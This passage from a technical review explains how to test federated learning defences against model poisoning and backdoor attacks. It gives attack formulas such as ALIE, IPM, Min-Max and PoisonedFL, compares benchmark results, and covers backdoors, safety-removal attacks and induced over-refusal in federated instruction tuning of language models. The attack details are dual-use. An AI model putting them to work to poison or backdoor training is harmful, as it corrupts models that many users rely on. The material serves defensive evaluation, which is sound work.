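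Sorted by size, the values are then 16 honest ones, 10 malicious ones and 24 honest ones. The 25th and 26th are both malicious, so the median is the value the attacker sent. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation is small, but the attacker repeats it in every coordinate and every round.

This version of the formula comes from FLPoison, a benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues. Their paper is also titled *SoK* but is unrelated to the review of certified robustness mentioned earlier. The original paper uses $(50-16)/50=0.68$ instead, which gives $z\approx0.47$. Only about 13 honest clients lie further out than that, so the attacker is three clients short of a majority.

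In the original paper's experiments, with 51 clients and 20 to 24% of them malicious, Baruch and colleagues used shifts of 1 and 1.5 standard deviations. These are larger than either formula gives, so the attack cannot have worked by capturing the median. Relative to the clean model's 59.6%, shifts of one standard deviation reduced accuracy on CIFAR10 by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under the plain mean. The plain mean lost the least accuracy for the same reason as in the ten-client example.

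Krum did worst because it favours updates that lie close to the others, and in many dimensions a malicious update can lie closer to the centre than the honest ones do. An honest update deviates from the average by about $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates, so it lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt d$ away. The malicious update lies $z\sigma\sqrt d$ away, which is closer when $z<1$.

Xie and colleagues found a related gap. Existing proofs bounded the distance between the rule's output and the true gradient, but for training to make progress the output also has to point the right way. Its inner product with the true gradient must not be negative. Near the end of training the true gradient is small, so an output can be close to it and still point in the opposite direction. In inner-product manipulation (IPM), all malicious clients therefore send a multiple of the reversed honest average:

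$$\Delta^{\mathrm{mal}}=-\varepsilon\,\bar\Delta,\qquad \varepsilon>0 .$$

This attack assumes that the attacker sees the honest updates. Unlike in sign flipping, the malicious clients agree on one vector and take its size into account.

How large the malicious values must be for an attack to work depends on the aggregation rule. The median fails when they are large. With honest values −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and malicious values −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest mean is positive. Krum fails when the malicious values are small. Xie and colleagues give an example with honest values 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5 and three malicious values of −0.1. Krum adds up the squared distances from each value to its four nearest neighbours and picks the value with the lowest sum. The sum is 0.0244 for −0.1 and 0.0304 for the best honest value, so Krum picks −0.1.

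Their experiments on CIFAR10 confirmed both failures, though nearly half of the 25 clients were malicious. Krum withstood the attack at $\varepsilon=10$ but not at small values of $\varepsilon$. Krum's inventors had also tested it against a reversed vector. They scaled the vector to a large length and Krum passed, which shows that a defence can pass a test because the attack was too strong.

The IPM formula in the FLPoison paper uses the sum of the honest updates, while Xie and colleagues use the mean. With 40 honest clients and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the FLPoison formula produces an update four times the size of the average honest one, which is too large to count as a small-$\varepsilon$ attack.

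### Searching for the largest harmful update

ALIE and IPM leave the size of the malicious update to a formula or a guess. Fang and colleagues search for it. Their attack, which some later papers call Stat-Opt, starts from the direction in which each parameter would move without an attack, $s_j=+1$ or $-1$. If $w$ is the model the server would have obtained and $w'$ the one it obtains under attack, the attacker solves

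$$\max\; s^{\top}(w-w') .$$

In other words, the attacker pushes each parameter as far as possible against its natural direction. The solution depends on the rule:

- Against Krum, the malicious clients send nearly identical updates $-\lambda s$. The attacker starts with a large $\lambda$ and halves it until Krum selects one of them.
- Against the median and the trimmed mean, they send values just beyond the honest extreme on the harmful side. Fang and colleagues prove that this is the best possible choice in a single round. Going further out gains nothing and makes the attack easier to notice.

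In the strong version the attacker sees all honest updates. In the weaker one, the attacker estimates them from what the malicious clients would honestly have sent, and places values three to four standard deviations out. These were the error rates for a neural network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits:

| Rule | No attack | Gaussian noise | Label flipping | Fang, own clients' data | Fang, all updates |
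|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Someone who had tested Krum only with noise and flipped labels would have concluded that attacks did not harm it. The theorems about these rules remain true, as Fang and colleagues point out, but they bound the error only up to a constant factor, and that factor could be 100.

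Researchers disagree about how much the Fang attack depends on knowing the rule. Fang and colleagues found that updates crafted against one rule also harmed others to varying degrees. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report no noticeable effect when the attacker doesn't know the rule, and designed two attacks that do without this knowledge. In both, the attacker starts from the honest average and moves away from it along a fixed harmful direction $p$:

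$$\Delta^{\mathrm{mal}}=\bar\Delta+\gamma p .$$

The direction can be the reversed average scaled to length one, its reversed signs, or the negative standard deviation of each coordinate. The attacker then looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which the malicious update still fits among the honest ones. In Min-Max, it may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

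$$\max_i\lVert\Delta^{\mathrm{mal}}-\Delta_i\rVert\le\max_{i,k}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_k\rVert .$$

In Min-Sum, its squared distances to the honest updates may add up to no more than those of the most outlying honest client:

$$\sum_i\lVert\Delta^{\mathrm{mal}}-\Delta_i\rVert^2\le\max_k\sum_i\lVert\Delta_k-\Delta_i\rVert^2 .$$

Here $i$ and $k$ index the honest updates. If the attacker sees only the updates that the malicious clients would have sent if they were honest, $i$ and $k$ index those instead.

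In the ten-client example, both conditions allow the attacker to send −0.4, the same as the lowest honest value. This lowers the trimmed mean to 0.03, the same result as sending −100. On CIFAR10, when the attacker couldn't see the honest updates, the Fang attack lowered accuracy by 11.8 points, ALIE by 30.0, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's rule-agnostic attack by 44.5.

### Copying an honest client

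In the Mimic attack by Karimireddy and colleagues, the malicious clients pick one honest client $i_*$ and copy its update in every round, $\Delta^{\mathrm{mal}}=\Delta_{i_*}$. No filter can tell the copies from the original by their content. The attacker has to see that client's update but does not need to know the aggregation rule.

The attack exploits differences between honest clients. Suppose half the honest clients hold the value +1 and half −1. The right average is about 0, but the median or Krum will return +1 or −1, and the attacker can decide which by submitting a few copies of that value. Over many rounds, the model learns one group's data at the expense of the rest.

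With 25 clients, five of them malicious, accuracy on MNIST was 37% under Krum, 64% under the median and 93% under the plain mean when data differed between clients. When all clients had similar data, accuracy stayed above 90% under every aggregation rule. In many tests, the data is shuffled evenly among clients, so those tests cannot detect this weakness.

Karimireddy and colleagues address this by averaging the updates in small random groups before applying the robust rule. Groups of size $s$ reduce the variance between honest inputs by a factor of $s$, but they can also multiply the malicious share by $s$, because one malicious member corrupts its group's average.

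### Pushing the same way in every round

All of these attacks choose a new malicious update each round, which leads to the cancellation mentioned earlier. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* measured how often the update's direction changes for the Fang attack on MNIST under the trimmed mean. At first, the attack reversed about 10% of the signs in its update from one round to the next, and the model's error was high. Later it reversed more than 40%, and the model recovered.

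The recovery follows from how the changes add up. If an attacker moves a parameter by a small amount $a$ in the same direction in each of 1,000 rounds, the parameter ends up $1000a$ from where it started, but if the direction is random each round, the distance is typically about $\sqrt{1000}\,a\approx32a$.

The paper's own attack, PoisonedFL, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2025, fixes the direction once. Before training, the attacker draws a random vector $r$ of +1s and −1s, and all malicious clients use it throughout:

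$$\Delta^{\mathrm{mal}}_t=c_t\,\lVert w_t-w_{t-1}\rVert\,(v_t\odot r),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The direction doesn't have to be chosen cleverly, since moving a model far enough in almost any random direction destroys it. The vector $v_t$ has length one and spreads the change over the coordinates in proportion to the attacker's estimate of the honest updates. The attacker obtains this estimate by subtracting a rescaled copy of the previous malicious update from the last change in the global model.

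The factor $c_t$ starts at 8. The attacker checks whether the model's movement over the last 50 rounds matches the signs in $r$ more often than chance would explain. If it doesn't, the attacker assumes the server has been filtering out the malicious updates and multiplies $c_t$ by 0.7. In a model with a million parameters, about 50.1% matching signs would be enough to pass this check.

The PoisonedFL attacker needs only the global models that every client receives. The tests used 1,200 genuine and 240 fake clients and sampled a tenth of all clients each round. Across five datasets, eight defences and the plain mean, the attack raised error rates by 16 to 91 percentage points, and in 29 of the 45 combinations the model did about as well as random guessing or worse. On MNIST with Multi-Krum, the error rose from 2% to 75%, while none of the seven earlier attacks had pushed it above 7%. On the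 Purchase data with the trimmed mean, the Fang attack produced a higher error than PoisonedFL (70% compared with 54%), though the Fang attacker could see every honest update.

### Attackers who do not communicate

Most of these attacks also require the malicious clients to agree on what to send. Mouri and colleagues argue that this is impractical on hundreds of thousands of hijacked phones, because firewalls can detect the traffic and the command server is a single point of failure. In their attack, XFED, published in April 2026, malware on each device works alone. It computes the device's honest update and subtracts a vector of length $\mu$ in the same direction:

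$$\Delta^{\mathrm{mal}}_i=\Delta_i-\mu\,\frac{\Delta_i}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert} .$$

The update reverses direction once $\mu$ exceeds $\lVert\Delta_i\rVert$, so this attack is sign flipping with a calibrated size. The malware calculates $\mu$ from the global model's past changes. For each coordinate, it adds four times the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median) to the median change, then sets $\mu$ to the length of the resulting vector. The paper's notation does not make clear whether the honest "update" means the change in parameters or the whole local model, so anyone who reimplements XFED should check the published code.

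The main tests gave the attacker 20% of the clients, mostly in small federations whose members all took part in every round and had similar data. On MNIST, XFED lowered accuracy by 7 to 81 points, depending on the defence. Losses were largest, around 80 points, under newer defences such as SignGuard and FLAME, which try to detect suspicious updates. Under the older rules, accuracy fell by 12 to 15 points, and the Fang attack did as much damage as XFED or more. FLTrust, in which the server compares updates with one computed from its own clean data, lost less than 9 points on every dataset in the main results. But many servers have no clean data, and in the PoisonedFL paper, that attack raised FLTrust's error on MNIST from 3% to 89%.

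XFED needs no communication, but it still requires infecting a fifth of the clients. It also differs from PoisonedFL less than it seems to, because each device could compute the PoisonedFL update from the global models alone if the malware carried $r$ from the start.

The two papers report very different results for PoisonedFL. In Mouri and colleagues' tests, it lowered accuracy by only 4.7 points against Multi-Krum on MNIST, compared with 73 in the original paper. Their honest clients had similar data, which leaves less room for malicious updates. At least some of their runs were also short, with 250 rounds on Fashion-MNIST, whereas the original attack ran for over 2,000 rounds on MNIST. PoisonedFL's effect accumulates over rounds, so it may not have had enough time. Neither explanation is certain, but an evaluator who sees PoisonedFL fail should extend the run before crediting the defence.

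### A minimum set

An evaluator can drop several of these attacks, because they probe the same weakness as a stronger one. The following six cover the weaknesses described above:

- Sign flipping with a large $\lambda$, for updates of unlimited size. The plain mean has to collapse here. If it doesn't, the test code is probably wrong.
- Label flipping, for bad data from clients that follow the protocol. It is the only one of the six that works where clients send examples rather than updates.
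- IPM with both a small and a large $\varepsilon$, such as 0.1 and 10, for rules that bound distance but not direction.
- Min-Max, for harmful updates that hide within the honest spread. It probes the same weakness as ALIE but measures the spread instead of assuming a normal distribution.
- Mimic, for rules that neglect minorities. The test data must differ between clients as much as the real data do.
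- PoisonedFL, for small effects that add up, over as many rounds as the real training will take.

XFED is worth adding if the threat model rules out coordination among attackers, and the Fang attack is worth adding if the defence is one of the aggregation rules it was written for. Tuning attacks to other defences takes separate work.

The set has seven configurations, counting IPM twice. Testing both the defence and the plain mean with five random seeds per configuration requires 70 attacked runs and 10 clean runs for each malicious share.

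## Testing with backdoor attacks

An evaluator can test for backdoors in much the same way as for untargeted attacks, by training with and without malicious clients and comparing the two models. But the comparison needs two numbers. One is clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary test inputs. The other is the attack success rate. Let $f$ be the trained model, $y^*$ the label the attacker wants, and $x\oplus g$ the input $x$ with the trigger $g$ added. Then

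$$\mathrm{ASR}=\Pr\big[f(x\oplus g)=y^*\;\big|\;y\ne y^*\big],$$

where $y$ is the input's true label. The condition excludes inputs that belong to the target class anyway. Without it, a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% on a test with ten equally common classes.

### Low success rates that mean nothing

A model that labels every picture "cat" has a clean accuracy of 10% on such a test. If the attacker's target is "bird", the attack success rate is zero, so someone who looked only at that rate would conclude that the model is perfectly robust.

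Real defences can come close to this. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of backdoor attacks and defences under common settings. One of the defences, Robust Learning Rate (RLR), adjusts the server's step for each parameter, and can reverse it, according to the signs of the clients' updates. On FEMNIST, RLR held the success rate of a simple trigger to 0.2%, compared with 65.2% under plain averaging. But a model trained under RLR with no attacker reached only 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% under plain averaging.

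Measuring clean accuracy during the attack would not always expose such a defence, because many evaluators start the attack from a model that has already finished training. If the server then threw away every update, the model would never change, so it would keep its accuracy and never learn the backdoor. Dao and colleagues therefore measure accuracy in a separate run, training from scratch under the defence with no attacker.

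Defences that filter out suspicious updates need a similar check. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR10 tests, 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 10 per round. Rounds with at least one malicious client contain 1.5 on average, so a filter that rejected every update in those rounds would catch all the malicious ones, and 15% of its rejections would be correct. In three of five attacks, a defence called BackdoorIndicator caught over 99% of malicious updates, and about 14% of its rejections were correct. In rounds with no malicious clients, it rejected 99.1% of updates. The 2.1% success rate of one attack against BackdoorIndicator is therefore not evidence that it can tell malicious updates from honest ones.

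A high success rate can mislead as well. In an attack called IBA, a neural network generates a faint alteration for each picture. Dao and colleagues found that these alterations fooled the model on up to 60% of CIFAR10 test pictures before the attacker had poisoned anything, so IBA is partly an evasion attack. This probably explains why it still succeeded every time when BackdoorIndicator blocked almost all malicious updates. An evaluator should also measure the success rate on the clean model and attribute only the increase to the poisoning.

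### What the evaluator has to choose

The attacker can add a trigger to ordinary inputs or target inputs that are naturally rare. A trigger can turn any input into an attack, but someone has to add it at prediction time. Rare inputs need no tampering at that stage, but the attack works only on that small group. Dao and colleagues found that most published attack code adds the trigger after normalising the picture's pixel values, whereas a real attacker can only change the picture before the system processes it.

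Most evaluators choose one target label and try to make the model assign it to inputs from every other class. The published code for Neurotoxin, a well-known attack, instead tries to make the model misclassify a single class as another. The two success rates are not comparable, because one pair of classes may be unusually easy or hard to confuse.

A malicious client usually mixes poisoned examples with ordinary ones. Dao and colleagues poisoned 20 of the 64 pictures in each training batch. With fewer poisoned examples, the model learns the backdoor more slowly, but the update looks more like an honest client's.

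Papers differ most in when the attackers take part. Some evaluators let all the attackers take part in one round with scaled-up updates (a single-shot attack). Others include them in every round for a while, insert one at fixed intervals, or select them by random sampling. An evaluator should report this timing as well as the number of malicious clients.

The attack then stops, and the evaluator measures how long the backdoor lasts while honest clients keep training. Dao and colleagues count the rounds for which the success rate stays above 50%. This measure underrates weaker attacks, because a backdoor already below 50% when the attack stops has a lifespan of zero, however slowly it fades. This happened with one of their attacks, which peaked at 50.5% and averaged 46.6% at the end of the attack. Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting the success rate after, say, 25, 50 and 100 honest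 rounds.

How long a backdoor lasts can also depend on the training algorithm. In Scaffold, a variant of federated learning, the server and clients exchange correction terms to compensate for differences in the clients' data. *Mind the Cost of Scaffold!* (ICCV 2025) describes an attack that tampers with these terms so that honest clients' own training shifts toward the backdoor. The backdoor stayed effective for over 60 rounds after the attack stopped, up to three times as long as earlier backdoors. A test with FedAvg would miss this attack because FedAvg doesn't use correction terms.

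### The main attacks

The simplest attack follows BadNets, an early backdoor method for models trained in one place. All malicious clients use the same small patch as the trigger and train normally on the mislabelled pictures. The other attacks change the trigger, the update or both:

- In a distributed backdoor attack (DBA), each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger. At test time the attacker uses the whole trigger.
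- In an edge-case attack, the malicious clients relabel naturally rare inputs. Honest clients hold few similar examples, so their training does little to correct the error.
- In Neurotoxin, the attacker confines the malicious update to parameters that honest clients hardly change, so that later honest training is less likely to overwrite the backdoor.
- In A3FL, one malicious client uses its own data and the current global model to optimise the trigger patch, then shares it with the others.

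### Replacing the model in one round

Averaging normally dilutes a malicious update. Model replacement undoes the dilution. Suppose $N$ clients report in a round, the server weights them equally, and it multiplies the average by a server learning rate $\eta$ (1 in ordinary FedAvg). The attacker has trained a backdoored model $w^*$ and sends $\Delta^{\mathrm{mal}}=\gamma(w^*-w_t)$. The new global model is

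$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{\eta\gamma}{N}(w^*-w_t)+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{\mathrm{honest}}\Delta_k .$$

If $\gamma=N/\eta$, the first two terms add up to exactly $w^*$. If training has nearly converged, the honest updates shift the result only slightly, because they are small and partly cancel out. With $\eta=1$, the attacker therefore has to scale the update by $N$, the number of clients in the round rather than in the whole federation. If the server weights clients by their number of examples, an attacker who can lie about that number needs even less scaling, which is why Dao and colleagues use equal weights.

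Suppose ten clients report, $\eta=1$, the backdoored model is at a distance of 2 from the current one, and honest updates have length 1. The malicious update moves the global model by 0.2, a tenth of the way, if the attacker doesn't scale it. If the attacker scales it by ten, it has length 20 and moves the model the whole way. If the server then shrinks any update longer than 1 to length 1, the malicious update moves the model by only 0.1, or 5% of the way. An attacker who gets one client into every round would still reach the backdoored model after 20 rounds if honest clients undid none of the movement. In practice they undo some of it, so the attack takes longer or stalls.

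A norm limit therefore rules out replacement in one round but not an attack spread over many rounds. In Dao and colleagues' tests with a fixed patch, norm clipping cut the success rate of the single-shot attack on CIFAR10 from 99.4% to 0%. When malicious clients instead sent unscaled updates whenever the server sampled them over 300 rounds, clipping cut the rate only from 58.2% to 48.9%, and on FEMNIST it had no benefit. An evaluator who ran only the single-shot attack would greatly overrate the defence.

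### BackFed's common setup

*BackFed* includes 14 attacks and 17 defences. Its main tasks are recognising objects (CIFAR10) and handwriting (MNIST and FEMNIST), judging whether tweets are positive, and predicting the next word in Reddit comments. The simulated federations have between 100 and 660,120 clients, and the server samples 10 to 100 of them per round.

The attacker controls 10% of clients, which can share triggers and updates. It doesn't know the honest clients' updates or the aggregation rule. The server sees individual updates and has no clean data. The main image tests start from a model that has converged without an attacker (at 74% accuracy on CIFAR10). The model trains for a while under the defence, then the attack runs for 300 rounds, and honest training follows for another 300.

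These are the success rates on CIFAR10 under random sampling, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The accuracy column comes from the separate runs without an attacker.

| Rule | Accuracy, no attacker | Fixed patch | DBA | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 74.8% | 58% | 38% | 47% | 97% | 100% |
| Norm clipping | 73.3% | 49% | 10% | 47% | 90% | 100% |
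| Trimmed mean | 70.8% | 83% | 42% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Median | 54.1% | 60% | 16% | 51% | 99% | 100% |
| Krum | 68.2% | 5% | 2% | 33% | 32% | 100% |
| RLR | 27.9% | 11% | 23% | 3% | 65% | 61% |

The fixed patch was more effective against the trimmed mean than against no defence, perhaps for the same reason that the trimmed mean did worse than the plain mean against the subtle attack in the ten-client example.

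Krum did much better, but it failed in the single-shot test on CIFAR10, where the attack's success rate was 76%. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled updates are far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum tends to select one of them.

Even apart from its accuracy, RLR is a weaker defense than its low average attack success rates imply. Each of the five attacks reached a 100% success rate in at least one round.

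Filtering did no better overall. About 4% of the updates flagged by FLAME, which looks for clusters of similar updates, were malicious under the fixed patch, while random flagging would have been right 15% of the time. Multi-Krum was right 83% of the time, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't know. FLDetector had identical precision and recall on CIFAR10 under all five attacks, which suggests that its decisions did not depend on the attack.

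For the two language tasks, Dao and colleagues used model replacement and had malicious clients poison all their examples. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards, with little lasting harm to ordinary performance.

These figures are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating risk, because 10% is far above the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered practical in a large federation.

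### Published claims that did not hold

Several earlier results depended on errors or favourable settings. Dao and colleagues report that the official code for A3FL allowed pixel values outside the valid range, and that the attack became much weaker when they corrected this. It still reached 97% on CIFAR10 but only 60% on FEMNIST. Neurotoxin's code used the same data to train and test the backdoor. The durability of Neurotoxin and a similar attack, Chameleon, also depended on whether all malicious clients trained on the same dataset. When their data differed, the clients chose different parameters to modify, some of which honest clients also used.

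Practical limits may weaken the attacks further. The revised abstract of *BackFed* adds that most of the attacks need so much training time that a server could exclude them by setting a deadline for updates.

The claim about DBA changed most. The original DBA paper reported that splitting a trigger among clients makes a backdoor stronger and longer-lasting, but Dao and colleagues found the opposite. With equally large triggers and equally many malicious clients, DBA succeeded less often than a fixed patch on both CIFAR10 (38% compared with 58%) and FEMNIST (0.2% compared with 65%). They attributed the difference to random sampling of clients, since the original tests forced all the attackers into the same rounds.

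*SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) identifies a more basic problem with the original comparison. It compared four attackers, each using a piece of the trigger, with one attacker using the whole trigger, so it couldn't separate the effect of splitting the trigger from the effect of having more attackers. Lian, Zeng and Wang added the missing case, four attackers who all use the whole trigger, and ran 875 simulations on image data.

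Going from one attacker to four or more raised the success rate in every comparison, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. When both versions were tuned equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. When Lian and colleagues recreated DBA's own setting, the split trigger's success rate after 100 honest rounds was 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker who struck once. But four attackers who each used the whole trigger beat that single attacker by 22.8 points, and one attacker who struck four times came within 6.1 points of those four.

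Splitting the trigger still matters, partly because the pieces become triggers themselves. In models trained on the pieces, the best single piece typically worked 86% as well as the whole trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. Splitting can also make the attack stronger, depending on where the pieces are placed. It brought no consistent gain in DBA's usual layout, which puts the pieces close together, but with the pieces in the four corners of the picture, the split trigger beat the whole one on several datasets. It also survived better when the server tried to reconstruct the trigger and train the model to ignore it. On CIFAR10, the success rate afterwards was 58% for the split trigger and 35% for the whole one.

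Lian and colleagues also looked at 15 papers that use DBA to test attacks or defences, and none measured the success rate of a single piece of the trigger. An evaluator who includes DBA should measure this, spread the pieces out, and run the same number of attackers with the whole trigger for comparison. Lian and colleagues tested only patches on pictures, with five random seeds per setting, so their results need replication, especially the one on layout.

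### Language models: unsafe and planted answers

In federated instruction tuning, clients jointly train a language model to follow instructions. They usually start from an already trained model and exchange small added matrices (LoRA adapters) instead of all the parameters. An attacker may want the model to comply with dangerous requests or to insert a chosen message into its answers. *FedGraph* (2026), a paper on defences, still calls backdoors in this setting underexplored.

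*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai et al., 2024) introduced the attack on safety. Malicious clients train on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which they can take from public safety datasets or generate with another model. The attack needs no trigger because the harmful request itself brings out the behaviour. It reduced the share of safe answers by up to 70%, and none of six established defences recovered more than 4 points. Ye and colleagues explain that malicious and honest updates look alike because both kinds of client train the model to give detailed answers, whether to harmful requests or ordinary ones.

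Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, measured the effect at different shares of malicious clients. They simulated ten clients with 500 examples each, sampled three per round and trained for 100 rounds. They then gave the model harmful requests and checked the answers in two ways, by matching patterns in the text and with MD-Judge, a language model trained to recognise unsafe answers. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, with ordinary conversations from LMSYS-Chat and harmful examples from BeaverTails:

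| Malicious clients | Safe, by pattern matching | Safe, by MD-Judge | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 91% | 76% | 2.72 |
| 2 of 10 | 61% | 21% | 3.18 |
| 3 of 10 | 52% | 15% | 3.18 |
| 5 of 10 | 46% | 8% | 3.34 |

The helpfulness score, which plays the role of clean accuracy, rose as the model became less safe, though it fell slightly with another set of ordinary conversations. The two safety measures also differ widely. With three malicious clients, the same model is safe about half the time on one measure and about a seventh of the time on the other, so a safety figure is hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it.

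Tao and colleagues tried seven robust aggregation rules and filters with three malicious clients. On this data, the best raised MD-Judge's figure only from 15% to 21%. However, the test conditions were unusually hard for these defences. When the server samples three of ten clients and three of the ten are malicious, malicious clients are the majority in 18% of rounds. Krum is also nearly meaningless with three updates, because the number of neighbours it considers, $n-f-2$, is zero if one of the three is malicious. The defences may therefore have failed as much because each round had so few clients as because the models were language models.

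Their own defence, a simple classifier that inspects the LoRA updates, restored the figure to 77%. But they trained the classifier beforehand on labelled updates from the same sources of harmful data that the attack used. The best version also relies on every client to maintain a second adapter for inspection, and a malicious client could falsify that adapter.

A model can learn planted answers without any client being malicious. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies honest clients that unknowingly train on poisoned public or crowd-sourced data. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on question-answering data spread over ten clients. The trigger was either a few meaningless strings or the ordinary word "Firstly". With 10% of the training data poisoned, the models gave the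 planted answer to between 92.8% and 99.5% of questions containing the trigger. With 2% poisoned, they still did so over 70% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. A common word is a worrying trigger because innocent users will type it.

Krum and FreqFed, a filter that examines the frequency patterns of updates, kept the attack's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, so Zhao and colleagues overstate the problem when they call existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" here. Both failed when more clients were poisoned, as expected of methods that assume an honest majority. A poisoned majority is quite plausible if many clients download the same contaminated dataset, and an evaluator can test this case by poisoning a small share of every client's data.

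Image benchmarks miss most of this because they count how often the model gives a fixed wrong label, and they usually put the poison on a minority of malicious clients. *BackFed*'s language tasks have the same limitation, since success there means one particular label or next word. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), the attacker poisons the safety training itself to make the model refuse requests and so introduce bias. A model that refuses too much could easily pass a test that counts only unsafe answers, so the evaluator should also count refusals of harmless requests, by topic and by the group of people they concern.

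All of these tests assume that the server is honest. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a malicious server that reconstructs clients' training text from their gradients and uses that text to plant a backdoor. Simulating malicious clients can't reveal this attack, so clients who don't trust the server's operator have to test the model they receive. They won't know the trigger, and finding an unknown backdoor can be computationally infeasible.

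## Reading the results of an attack-by-attack evaluation

An attack-by-attack evaluation produces a grid of accuracies and success rates, with a figure for each attack on each defence. Readers usually see only a summary, such as an average or a ranking, which can leave out what they need to know. FLPoison, the benchmark that Zhang, Liu and colleagues published in *SoK* in February 2025, is a useful example because it covers so many combinations of attack and defence.

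### What FLPoison varied and what it held fixed

Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences. Eight of the attacks are untargeted, and the other seven are designed to cause particular errors, mostly through a backdoor. The researchers used two datasets (MNIST with a small network and CIFAR-10 with a larger one), two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data among clients. That makes 15 × 17 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2,040 settings.

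Zhang and colleagues trained the models with FedSGD and FedOpt. In FedOpt, the server multiplies the average update by its own learning rate. They set this rate to 1, so FedOpt here is FedAvg with equally weighted clients. In the uniform split, every client has the same mix of classes. In the heterogeneous split, they drew each client's mix from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate uneven proportions.

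Every client took part in every round, so the results provide little evidence about cross-device federations. Zhang and colleagues mostly kept the attack settings from the original papers instead of tuning each attack to each defence. They also describe only the version of the Fang attack written for Krum, so they probably never tested the median and the trimmed mean against the versions written for those defences.

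The share of malicious clients matters most. FLPoison used 24 malicious clients out of 50 in one set-up and 4 out of 20 in the other, and details elsewhere in the paper suggest that the first was MNIST and the second CIFAR-10. The set-up with 24 of 50 did not meet the conditions that some defences require. Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, but both sides equal 50. Bulyan requires $n\ge 4f+3$, which means at least 99 clients. On MNIST, Krum and Bulyan did worse against untargeted attacks than the plain mean (58.4% and 56.4% average accuracy, compared with 62.4%), while on CIFAR-10 both did better.

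Bucketing, which first averages updates in small groups, came last on both datasets. According to the conditions Zhang and colleagues list, it needs $2f+2<n/s$ for groups of size $s$, and neither set-up satisfies this for groups of two or more. Its low scores are therefore not evidence against using it when fewer clients are malicious.

### Rankings that do not transfer

These are average accuracies over all defences. The first two columns also average over both algorithms and both data splits.

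| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MNIST, FedSGD, uniform data | MNIST, FedSGD, heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% | 96.9% | 93.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.5% | 50.3% | 58.0% | 66.2% |
| Sign flipping | 57.9% | 54.2% | 51.5% | 42.3% |
| ALIE | 57.6% | 70.1% | 88.7% | 31.6% |
| IPM | 56.4% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 42.1% |
| Fang | 60.9% | 50.5% | 67.6% | 45.9% |
| Min-Max | 60.3% | 65.7% | 87.2% | 27.6% |
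| Min-Sum | 57.3% | 65.7% | 87.9% | 26.0% |
| Mimic | 93.7% | 65.5% | 95.9% | 91.2% |

Gaussian noise was the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 and the second weakest on MNIST. ALIE caused a drop of 37.5 points on MNIST but only 1.1 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 models can still be vulnerable to ALIE, since Baruch and colleagues severely damaged them with shifts of one standard deviation.

Zhang and colleagues blame the small shift that ALIE's formula gave on CIFAR-10. The formula depends only on the number of clients and how many are malicious, so the dataset cannot be the reason the shift was small. The formula gives $z\approx1.43$ for 24 malicious clients out of 50 and $z\approx0.16$ for 4 out of 20. The two columns therefore probably differ more because of the number of attackers than because of the images.

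Min-Max and Min-Sum were nearly harmless on uniform MNIST data under FedSGD but were the strongest attacks on heterogeneous data, because they let the malicious update stray about as far as honest updates differ from each other.

The training algorithm also affects how well attacks work, especially backdoors. Neurotoxin's success rate on uniform MNIST data was 15.2% under FedSGD and 74.6% under FedOpt. When the data went from uniform to heterogeneous, the edge-case attack's success rate fell from 70.7% to 31.9% under FedSGD but rose from 57.5% to 78.9% under FedOpt.

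The ranking of defences also changes with the dataset and the training algorithm. On MNIST, targeted attacks had their lowest average success rate, 18.8%, against FLTrust. On CIFAR-10 their average success rate was 46.3% against FLTrust and 8.6% against Multi-Krum. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, was the second-best defence against untargeted attacks on heterogeneous MNIST data under FedSGD, with 81.1% accuracy. Under FedOpt its accuracy fell to 41.5%, below the plain mean, and on CIFAR-10 it failed to run because its settings did not suit the task. Mouri and colleagues also found that it did badly with few malicious clients, better with more, and badly again with many.

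Some rankings were the same on both datasets. FLTrust and Divide-and-Conquer were the two best defences against untargeted attacks, and the fixed patch was the most successful backdoor. But FLPoison's 15 attacks do not include PoisonedFL, which defeated FLTrust on MNIST in its inventors' tests, so even these rankings apply only to the attacks tested.

Averaging over defences can also hide a serious failure. On heterogeneous MNIST data under FedSGD, Mimic lowered the average by only 2.5 points. The average would fall by the same amount if 16 defences lost nothing and the seventeenth lost 42.5 points. Mimic's effect did vary widely between defences in Karimireddy and colleagues' tests.

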